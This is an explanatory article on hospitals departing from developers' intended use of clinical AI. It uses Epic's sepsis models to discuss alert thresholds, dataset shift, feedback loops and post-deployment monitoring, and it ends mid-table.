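# When deployers should override a developer's intended use of an AI system

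## What is an intended use, and what counts as overriding it?

The developer of an AI system normally states its intended use: what task it is for, who should operate it, whose cases it should assess, and where it should be used. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, does not always follow that statement. A hospital may change a software setting, give the output to different staff, run the software on kinds of patients the developer never studied, use it for another purpose, or retrain it on local records. Much of the research on such changes comes from medicine, where hospitals buy prediction software from outside companies and researchers can compare its warnings with patients' outcomes.

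Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the second version of its Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v2) in 2022. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early fluids and antibiotics are associated with fewer deaths. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff see a warning when the score reaches an alert threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation of the model, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). If a hospital's doctors think that 25 misses too many patients and set the threshold at 9, they have overridden a suggestion. It is less clear whether they have also overridden the intended use, and answering that question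 would not establish whether their patients are safer.

### The statement and the instructions

The builder in this example is the developer, which some laws call the vendor, manufacturer or provider, and the hospital is the deployer. Even the industry has not settled how the two should divide responsibility. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) describes developers, implementers and users working from different ethics and quality frameworks, with no clear account of who must do what.

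European Union law defines a medical device's intended use by what the manufacturer states in the label, the instructions, the sales and promotional material, and the clinical evaluation. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) presents this definition alongside that of ISO 14971, an international risk-management standard. The standard is more specific about content and lists six items: the medical indication, the part of the body, the patient population, the user, the environment of use, and the operating principle, which covers the input, the output and how the user should act on the output. The stated use matters legally because the clinical evidence behind a European authorisation relates to it.

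*SMART* (2026), a proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives a fuller example. Its sample record is for a model that estimates the risk of a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, over the next 12 months. The record restricts the model to hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis and at least a year of medical history on file. It rules out using the model to diagnose the disease or grade its severity, and includes a warning that the output is an estimate of risk.

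Instructions for use are more detailed directions about inputs, settings, workflow and limits. For example, Epic advises hospitals using ESM v2 to disregard any score from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count is not yet available, because it found those early scores too variable. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that advice at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the University of Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases from the analysis, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a score that was usable under Epic's advice. A hospital that follows the instruction therefore has no usable warning for such patients, and acting on their early scores would go against it.

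In the United States, "off-label use", the older medical term, means any use of a drug or device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a survey of radiotherapy software, applies this definition to AI. The term depends on an authorised label, so it has no strict meaning for software that no regulator has reviewed. "Departure" is broader and covers any use that differs from the developer's statement or instructions.

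### What moving a threshold does

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained ESM v2 on records from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then ran it on 198,494 visits to those hospitals in a silent trial, in which staff could not see the scores. About 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis. The table applies their results to 1,000 imagined patients, rounded to whole people, first at a threshold so high that the model finds only 60% of the cases and then at a threshold of 9.

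| | Higher threshold | Threshold of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged | 17 | 24 |
| Sepsis, missed | 12 | 5 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 70 | 187 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 901 | 784 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 82% |
| Specificity | 93% | 81% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 11% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, which is 24 of 29 at the lower threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 784 of 971. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 24 of 211. For sensitivity, the higher column is a reasonable substitute for Epic's suggested threshold of 25. When Tuttle and colleagues tested a copy of the model without local training at Tufts Medicine, it found 62% of cases at a threshold of 25.

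Lowering the threshold therefore finds seven more patients with sepsis and flags 117 more patients who do not have it, roughly 17 false alarms for each extra case. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the hospital. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends considering staffing and intensive-care beds as well as the model's accuracy when choosing the threshold. A ward with a spare nurse to check each alert can handle 187 false alarms. A short-staffed ward is more likely to develop alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts. The seven extra patients benefit only if the alert reaches someone before the doctors would have acted anyway, which the table does not show.

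Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. If sepsis were twice as common and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed at the values in the right-hand column, about 21% of flagged patients would have it instead of 11%. This is one reason a value measured at the developer's test hospitals may not hold elsewhere.

Two further measures concern the score itself. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Dutta and colleagues found 0.89. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUROC because the ranking of patients stays the same, so a developer can truthfully report a high AUROC while a hospital gets more alerts than its staff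 can handle.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients it puts at 20% risk turn out to have the condition. The raw scores of ESM v2 are not calibrated in this way, and a score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A given score also means different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold that would catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, after each had tuned the model to its own patients. A single threshold from the developer therefore cannot suit every hospital. A threshold of 25, for example, would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

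The same measures apply to scores for clinical deterioration, which means a hospital patient getting so much worse that they need intensive care or die. Epic also makes one of these scores, the Epic Deterioration Index.

### What a deployer can change

The mildest departures concern a setting that the developer leaves open. Hospitals using the first version of Epic's sepsis model chose different alert thresholds. Harris Health in Houston alerted its emergency doctors at a score of 6, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes as Epic's recommendation. A hospital studied in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* used 10. For the second version, Epic's threshold of 25 is a starting value, and health systems pick their own after measuring the model on their own cases. So the doctors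 who chose 9 filled a gap in the instructions, provided they measured first. If they chose it on instinct, they skipped a step that the developer's approach relies on.

A setting left open to deployers can still greatly reduce a model's performance. Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts, and Tuttle and colleagues simulated the effect by silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert. In an hour-by-hour test, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

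Changes to users or workflow are more likely to conflict with something the developer wrote. Some radiology software is meant as a second reader, which checks a scan after the radiologist has looked at it. Using such a tool as the first reader is unacceptable and may endanger the patient, according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging. A hospital that reverses the reading order contradicts the developer's instructions if they specify an order, and otherwise makes its own design decision without knowing whether anyone has tested the reversed order.

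A change of population can also either contradict a system's record or stay within its stated limits. Running the lung-disease model on a 35-year-old patient contradicts its record, which sets a minimum age of 40. Running it on a 60-year-old who also has advanced cancer contradicts no limit in the record, though the developer may have had little data on such patients.

A change of purpose is the clearest case of override, and regulators have objected to it. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to American healthcare providers after learning that some were not using stroke-triage software as intended. It warned that using the software, which looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, outside its stated purpose could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. Statistical evidence that incorrect use causes problems is weaker. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 FDA-authorised AI devices and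 estimated that incorrect use was associated with about three times the hazard of a recall. The interval around that estimate ran from just under 1 (where 1 means no difference) to nearly 11, and a recall is only a rough indicator of patient harm.

The deployer can also alter the model itself. Epic, the developer of ESM v2, invites this kind of local adaptation. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the type of model and its inputs, and the hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. The same retraining without Epic's approval would contradict the terms on which it supplied the tool. Under European Union law, a large enough change (a "substantial modification") can make the hospital responsible as if it were the manufacturer.

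Finally, staff can switch a tool off or ignore it. One hospital told CAP Today, a trade magazine for pathologists, that staff responded to perhaps 50 to 60 percent of its sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. An intended-use statement explains how to use a product but seldom requires anyone to use it, so ignoring the product rarely contradicts the developer. The expectation that staff will use it comes from other sources, such as the hospital's own policy or colleagues who assume the software is monitoring the ward.

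### Why the line is often unclear

Departures can be sorted this way only if the intended-use statement is complete enough. Van Leeuwen and colleagues asked the vendors of 203 radiology AI products on the European market for their intended-use statements and obtained 157. After removing duplicates and discontinued products, they scored 139 statements against the six items. Only seven contained all six, and 78 contained three or fewer.

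Most statements specified the part of the body (115) and the operating principle (116), but only 29 specified the patient population and 24 the environment of use. Statements for products certified under the EU's current device regulation included the population somewhat more often (10 of 32) than those for products certified under the older rules (19 of 107). Some vendors may have sent the researchers a shortened text, which would exaggerate the gaps, but the researchers also gave credit for vague mentions, which would hide some.

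*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), a smaller study, credited 11 of 14 certified radiology products with full information on intended use, but it checked only the medical task, the type of image and the output. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found roughly these matters well covered, so the two studies are broadly consistent. Developers tend to describe what the software does but say much less about the patients and places it is for, which are the things a hospital is most likely to change.

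A newer and larger American count also found that statements often omit patient age. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the statements for 948 AI devices on the FDA's list as of November 2024, and 565 of the statements, about 60%, did not mention it. United States labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. A children's hospital that uses one of these 565 products cannot tell from the statement whether it is following the intended use.

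Some intended-use statements contradict themselves. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found disclaimers in 56 of the 139 statements they reviewed, and in 13 cases the disclaimer contradicted the product's own claim. One chest X-ray tool lists suspected findings and marks their locations, but its statement says that the tool is not a diagnostic device and should not help determine a patient's management. It is hard to see how a radiologist could use the list without breaching that disclaimer. Such a disclaimer does more to shift risk to users than to guide them, so breaching it is weak evidence that a hospital is careless.

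In Europe, promotional material also helps to define the intended use. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared advertising with FDA clearance summaries for 119 devices with substantial software. For 15 of them, the advertising claimed AI capabilities that the summary did not mention, and 8 more were borderline. The comparison covered only whether a company advertised AI, so it does not show that these companies promoted uses outside the clearance. But a buyer who relies on the advertising may have a different product in mind from the one the regulator reviewed.

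Clinicians disagree about how closely users should keep to the developer's intended purpose. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025) reports a pilot survey in which some respondents thought that restricting AI to its designed purpose would stifle innovation, and one pointed to doctors who prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted no off-label use at all, because the designed use is the one that somebody has probably evaluated. Even those who favoured flexibility accepted that it was risky, and one proposed requiring ethical approval first.

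## Why can a safety result stop holding in a new setting?

A developer's test measures how often a system was wrong on one set of cases. For a sepsis model, those cases come from particular hospitals in particular years, with their own patients, laboratory equipment, record-keeping habits and ways of treating infection. A hospital that buys the model wants to know how often it will be wrong on the patients who arrive next month. The developer's error rate predicts this only under certain conditions, which can be stated exactly with a little notation.

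Let x stand for everything the model reads about a patient, y for what happens to the patient, and f(x) for the model's output. A loss function, ℓ(f(x), y), puts a cost on each error. In the simplest version a wrong output costs 1 and a right one costs 0. P(x, y) is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs among the test cases, and Q(x, y) is how often it occurs at the hospital. The expected loss, or average cost of error, is then:

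Under the test distribution: R(f, P) = Σ P(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

Under the deployment distribution: R(f, Q) = Σ Q(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

Each sum runs over every combination of x and y. The developer estimates R(f, P), but the hospital's patients face R(f, Q). Testing on another 100,000 patients from the hospitals in the developer's original test makes the estimate of R(f, P) more precise but brings it no closer to R(f, Q).

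For the test to predict performance at the hospital, f must be the same model with the same settings and inputs. The loss must also reflect the harm errors do at this hospital, where a false alarm may take up the only free nurse. Finally, Q must equal P, or differ from it only in ways that leave the average loss unchanged. A difference between P and Q is called dataset shift.

Since P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y given x), a difference can lie in the mix of inputs, in the outcomes that go with given inputs, or in both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these using an example from outside medicine. They trained a model on demographic data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. To explain such a drop, they construct a shared population, S, made up mostly of the kinds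 of people common in both states. If rP(x) is the model's average loss in West Virginia on people with characteristics x, and rQ(x) is the same quantity in Maryland, then:

R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = (S(rP) − P(rP)) + (S(rQ) − S(rP)) + (Q(rQ) − S(rQ))

Here S(rP) means the average of rP over the shared population, and so on. The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and reweighting the old data may then be enough. The second is large if people with the same characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states, in which case the deployer needs new data on outcomes or extra variables. The third is large if the model does badly on people who are rare or absent in West Virginia, and the remedy is to survey them. A deployer cannot work out which of these to do from a single figure for lost accuracy.

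### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Statisticians usually sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. The table uses the types from *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), with hospital examples added.

| Type | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The risk for a patient with given inputs | More elderly patients, with the same risk at each age |
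| Prevalence shift | How common the condition is | How patients with the condition, and those without it, appear in the data | The same disease, but rarer, at a community clinic |
| Concept shift | The risk for a patient with given inputs | In the pure case, the mix of inputs | A fever that used to suggest bacterial infection now suggests a new virus |

Covariate shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct. If only the mix of patients differs, an analyst can weight each test case by Q(x)/P(x), so that a group twice as common at the new hospital counts twice, and estimate the deployment loss from the test results. This fails for any group missing from the test. If the developer tested no children, reweighting the adult cases won't give the error rate for children.

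A new setting often changes several things at once. In a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues group the causes by what doctors might notice: changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The letter's supplement collects published cases. A model built at a university hospital to predict outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 there and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. A system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in its pilot study and less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals.

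A safety result can stop holding even when the patients are the same. In another of the supplement's cases, a model for predicting deaths in intensive care suddenly deteriorated when the hospital replaced its data-management software, because the new software recorded the same measurements in a slightly different form. Researchers also ran a commercial melanoma detector on the same skin lesions before and after someone had marked them with a surgical pen, and its specificity differed by up to 40%. A dermatologist who marks lesions and a family doctor who doesn't would in effect be using tools of different quality, even if both followed the instructions.

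Concept shift is harder to repair. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes two forms. In one, centres label the same scan differently, perhaps because one uses senior radiologists and another uses trainees. In the other, the disease itself looks different in the body from one population to the next. Correcting either requires strong assumptions about how the difference arose. Sepsis is especially prone to differences in labelling. When the American government introduced new sepsis billing codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to research cited in the supplement, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably started recording milder cases as sepsis. A model trained on the older records would have been predicting sepsis under a narrower definition than the one hospitals later used.

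Anyone who sees only the totals would take that episode for prevalence shift, and such confusion is common. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) is about estimating how common a condition is among cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift, yet the two call for opposite treatment of the model's risk estimates. A correct 20% risk remains correct for each patient under pure covariate shift but not under prevalence shift. In the latter case, as González and colleagues point out, a model generally cannot be well calibrated for two groups if the condition is more common in one than in the other. The hospital has to know something about why its patients differ before it can choose a correction.

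### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

A short formula shows exactly how positive predictive value depends on prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, and use it at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | 6% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
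|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 60 | 20 |
| Have it and are flagged | 36 | 12 |
| Do not have it but are flagged | 113 | 118 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 9% |

The same software has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, but staff at one see about three false alarms for each true alert, and staff at the other see nearly ten. If the developer tested the model where 6% of patients had the condition, alerts at the second hospital would be correct far less often than the brochure suggested, even if nobody misused the product.

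At Tufts Medicine, Tuttle and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% for ESM v2 at a threshold of 25, and 3.3% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. From these figures, the formula gives a positive predictive value of just under 15%, close to the measured 14.5%. The values agree as a matter of arithmetic, since all the figures come from the same patients. But the formula fails badly when the same sensitivity and specificity are applied to groups with a different prevalence. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and in 7.0% of stays by patients over 69, so the formula predicts positive predictive values of about 3% for the younger group and 27% for the older group. The measured values were 23% and 14%, which means the alerts were more reliable for the younger patients.

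The reason is that specificity was 99% in the younger group and only 68% in the older one. Older hospital patients tend to have several illnesses at once, and a plausible explanation is that their abnormal test results raise the score whether or not they have sepsis. Medical statisticians use the term "spectrum effect" when a test's accuracy depends on the kind of patient. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence in about one in three. It also describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with systolic blood pressure up to 140, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it, compared with 3.8 times among people with higher pressure. The prevalence calculation is therefore a useful first warning that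 alerts may be less reliable at a new site, but it does not replace measuring sensitivity and specificity there.

### When staff act on the output

Using a model also changes a hospital's own data, so the deployment distribution Q depends partly on the model. When an alert leads staff to treat a patient who then avoids the predicted outcome, the records contain a high score followed by a good result.

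*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure stays up. Suppose the model correctly puts 100 patients at 40% risk and treatment prevents half of the expected 40 events. An evaluator who compares predictions with outcomes will see 20 events and conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two, and more effective treatment would make this apparent error larger.

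The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful model can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best forecasts. The forecasts are accurate, since fast-growing tumours kill sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would have benefited. Those patients die sooner than before, and the survival gap between the groups widens. The model's AUROC stays high or even rises, so a centre that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

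Retraining can make this worse, even though a hospital would see it as careful adaptation to its own patients. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors withhold ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO, and they die. A later version trained on those deaths predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient.

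van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration that runs against ordinary practice. If a model is well calibrated both before deployment and after it, then either doctors treated patients as they had before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. Perfectly stable calibration is thus a sign that the model was useless for treatment decisions. The proof covers a simplified case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. Under the same assumptions, a fall in AUROC after deployment can mean that patients are doing better, and the authors suggest that this might apply to a critical 2021 evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model. It is a fair warning, but it can't settle that case, because doctors were already treating some patients for sepsis and not others long before the software arrived.

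A silent trial avoids the problem because nobody sees the model's scores, so nobody can act on them. Tuttle and colleagues collected their data this way. For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show whether patients would fare better once the alerts go live. To test that, both papers on feedback recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign wards or clinical teams to work with or without the model. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients or the model may have changed again.

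### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

In spring 2020, hospitals' patients changed within weeks, but the hospitals kept using the same software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected scores from the first version of Epic's sepsis model at hospitals in four American health systems. They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, at most one per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

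| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the increase in the share came from hospitals cancelling routine surgery, which removed many low-risk patients from the count. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14%, or 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model scored as sicker. The share rose at most of the larger hospitals, while results at the smaller ones were mixed.

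The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. The 24-hospital study, which shares an author with that paper, is more cautious. It did not measure the model's accuracy, and it notes that more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many of the extra alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger.

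The pause could still have been right. Hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and it may have suited COVID-19 patients poorly. Nurses also had less time to spare. False alarms were therefore more harmful and true alarms perhaps less useful, so the expected loss in the notation above could have increased even if the model ranked patients as well as before. The study counted alerts but did not measure outcomes, so whether Michigan's patients did better without the alerts is unknown.

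### Detecting and correcting shift

Michigan learned of its problem from nurses. Automated methods are meant to give an earlier and more reliable warning, but developers and hospitals often skip them, according to *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing shifts. Teams tend to check one variable at a time and so miss changes in how variables occur together. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for treating monitoring as formal hypothesis testing. The hospital assumes that nothing has changed and raises an alarm only when new data would be improbable under that assumption. This at least lets the hospital decide in advance how many false alarms about the model it will tolerate.

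The main practical difficulty is that outcomes arrive late. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect shifts without outcomes, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. A separate detector compared the model's outputs for recent and earlier patients, and reported a shift if the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. It found shifts between hospital types, among patients from nursing homes, and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two common blood tests. Those changes in testing reduced the model's performance in several patient groups, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

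Some of the expected shifts did not appear. Two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects damage to the heart, with a more sensitive version. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist includes this change as an example, yet the detector found no shift. It also found none for the pandemic period as a whole, though it did find one for April 2020. A checklist of causes helps a hospital decide where to look, but the hospital still has to measure whether a shift has occurred.

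This kind of detector also misses pure concept shift, in which the same fevers and blood counts begin to mean something different. It monitors only the model's outputs, which depend only on the inputs and so stay the same. Hospitals can discover the shift only from outcomes or from staff who notice that the scores no longer match their patients. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report such mismatches to a committee that can retrain the model or turn it off.

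Detection is also of limited use if it cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor meant to respond only to changes that worsen predictions, and tests it on hospital records among other data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) provides a mathematical bound on a model's error under both kinds of shift together, with ways to estimate each shift from real data. It also shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the new setting contains kinds of cases absent from the old one, as when a hospital uses a model on new patients. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation on 186,266 retinal photographs, found detectors that worked for medical images, but recommended testing them on past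 shifts in a deployed product before relying on them live. According to the paper, manufacturers will probably be able to run such checks more easily than outside auditors, because the checks require detailed knowledge of the product.

Estimates of how much performance a model loses under shift, and how much correction recovers, vary widely. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 with sepsis, the time gap led to one more missed case and seven more false alarms. A specialised correction method missed about as many cases as ordinary training on records up to 2016.

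The Toronto researchers report a far larger effect. During the pandemic, updating the model whenever the detector found a shift raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. That figure is hard to accept at face value because the AUROC cannot exceed 1. The unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance, over a period in which the detector found no overall shift. The researchers also found that updating in response to detected shifts worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. This more modest finding is easier to believe, although it comes from a simulation on past records.

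### Why following the instructions is not enough

Departures from the intended use differ in how much of the developer's evidence they may invalidate. A hospital that lowers the alert threshold but has patients like those in the test can still use the developer's results, provided they include sensitivity and specificity at the new threshold. A hospital that retrains the model has replaced f, so the published figures describe a different model. Using an adult model in a children's ward keeps the model f but changes the patient population Q, perhaps to one the test gave no information about.

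A hospital that follows every instruction keeps f as the developer tested it, but it cannot control Q in the same way. Its patients may be older than the test patients, its laboratory may report results in a different format, or a new virus may arrive. At Tufts, a ward for the over-70s that followed Epic's advice and used ESM v2 at a threshold of 25 would have had a specificity of 68%, compared with 88% across all patients. A more precise intended-use statement would help deployers see when their setting no longer matches the test, but few of the radiology statements that van Leeuwen and colleagues scored named the environment of use.

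Following the developer's intended use is therefore some evidence of safety at hospitals that resemble the test sites, but much weaker evidence at those that don't. Weaker evidence of safety doesn't show that the model is harmful. For example, the same model at the same threshold had a specificity of 99% in Tufts patients under 34, much better than the overall figure. When a hospital already differs from the test sites, departing from the intended use may correct the mismatch. In Toronto, community hospitals did best with a model first trained on community-hospital patients, which raised their AUROC by about 0.05, whereas adding more community data to a model made it steadily worse at the academic hospitals.

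## How did Epic's first sepsis model perform when hospitals used it as supplied?

Epic's first sepsis model (ESM v1) left hospitals little to adjust. It is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed number (a coefficient), adds up the results, and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

Risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

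Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age, temperature, a laboratory result or a past diagnosis, and each b is its coefficient. "Penalised" means the fitting procedure favours small coefficients, which helps stop the formula from reproducing chance patterns in the training data. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It supplied the same coefficients to every customer, but each hospital set its own alert threshold. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), so a hospital that sent alerts at 6 was using the model as its developer advised.

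Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model with little public evidence of how well it worked. Epic's documentation, which only its customers could read, gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk to Ohio hospitals, noted that more than 100 institutions were using the model and asked where the data was. Many hospitals did not produce their own data. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally.

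### The Michigan study

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that they used the scores of 27,697 adult patients over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. A hospitalisation counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis and the patient showed two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By this standard, 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%, involved sepsis.

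The AUROC was 0.63. The table shows what happened at a threshold of 6, with some cells worked out from the study's totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) while flagging 18% of all hospitalisations. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Doctors had given most of the 843 correctly flagged patients timely antibiotics anyway, so the number of correct flags overstates the model's usefulness. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

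The workload depended on how staff responded to alerts. If they examined each patient only at the first alert, they would examine eight to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. Few wards could sustain the 109 evaluations per case that Healthcare Innovation reported from the same study for staff looking for sepsis within the next four hours.

Epic disputed the study. It said in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending doctors and ward nurses. A higher threshold would have addressed the complaint about alert fatigue by producing fewer false alarms, but not the complaint about accuracy. The model would have missed even more than 1,709 cases, and its AUROC would still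 have been 0.63.

Successful treatment after alerts is also unlikely to have lowered the measured AUROC, as van Amsterdam and colleagues suggested it had. Kamran and colleagues, who worked at the same hospital, mention that the 2021 study excluded hospitalisations that were eligible for alerts, so staff would not have received alerts about the patients who remained.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

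Differences between Michigan's patients and those at Epic's three development sites may explain some of the gap. More of it probably comes from how Michigan and Epic judged whether a prediction was correct. They tested the same model, but they defined sepsis differently and scored the predictions over different periods.

In Malcom's article for the university's health system, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, described two problems. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and cases they missed could count as non-cases. Singh said that Epic's analysis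 was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

That concession is fair, but the two definitions are not equally useful to a hospital. Hospitals buy sepsis alerts to start treatment earlier. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered treatment can predict the eventual diagnosis very well without giving the doctor any new information.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They gave each hospitalisation the highest score the model had produced up to a cut-off point, and then varied that point. In the strictest version, they discarded every score produced after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

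| Scores counted up to | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | Positive predictive value at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
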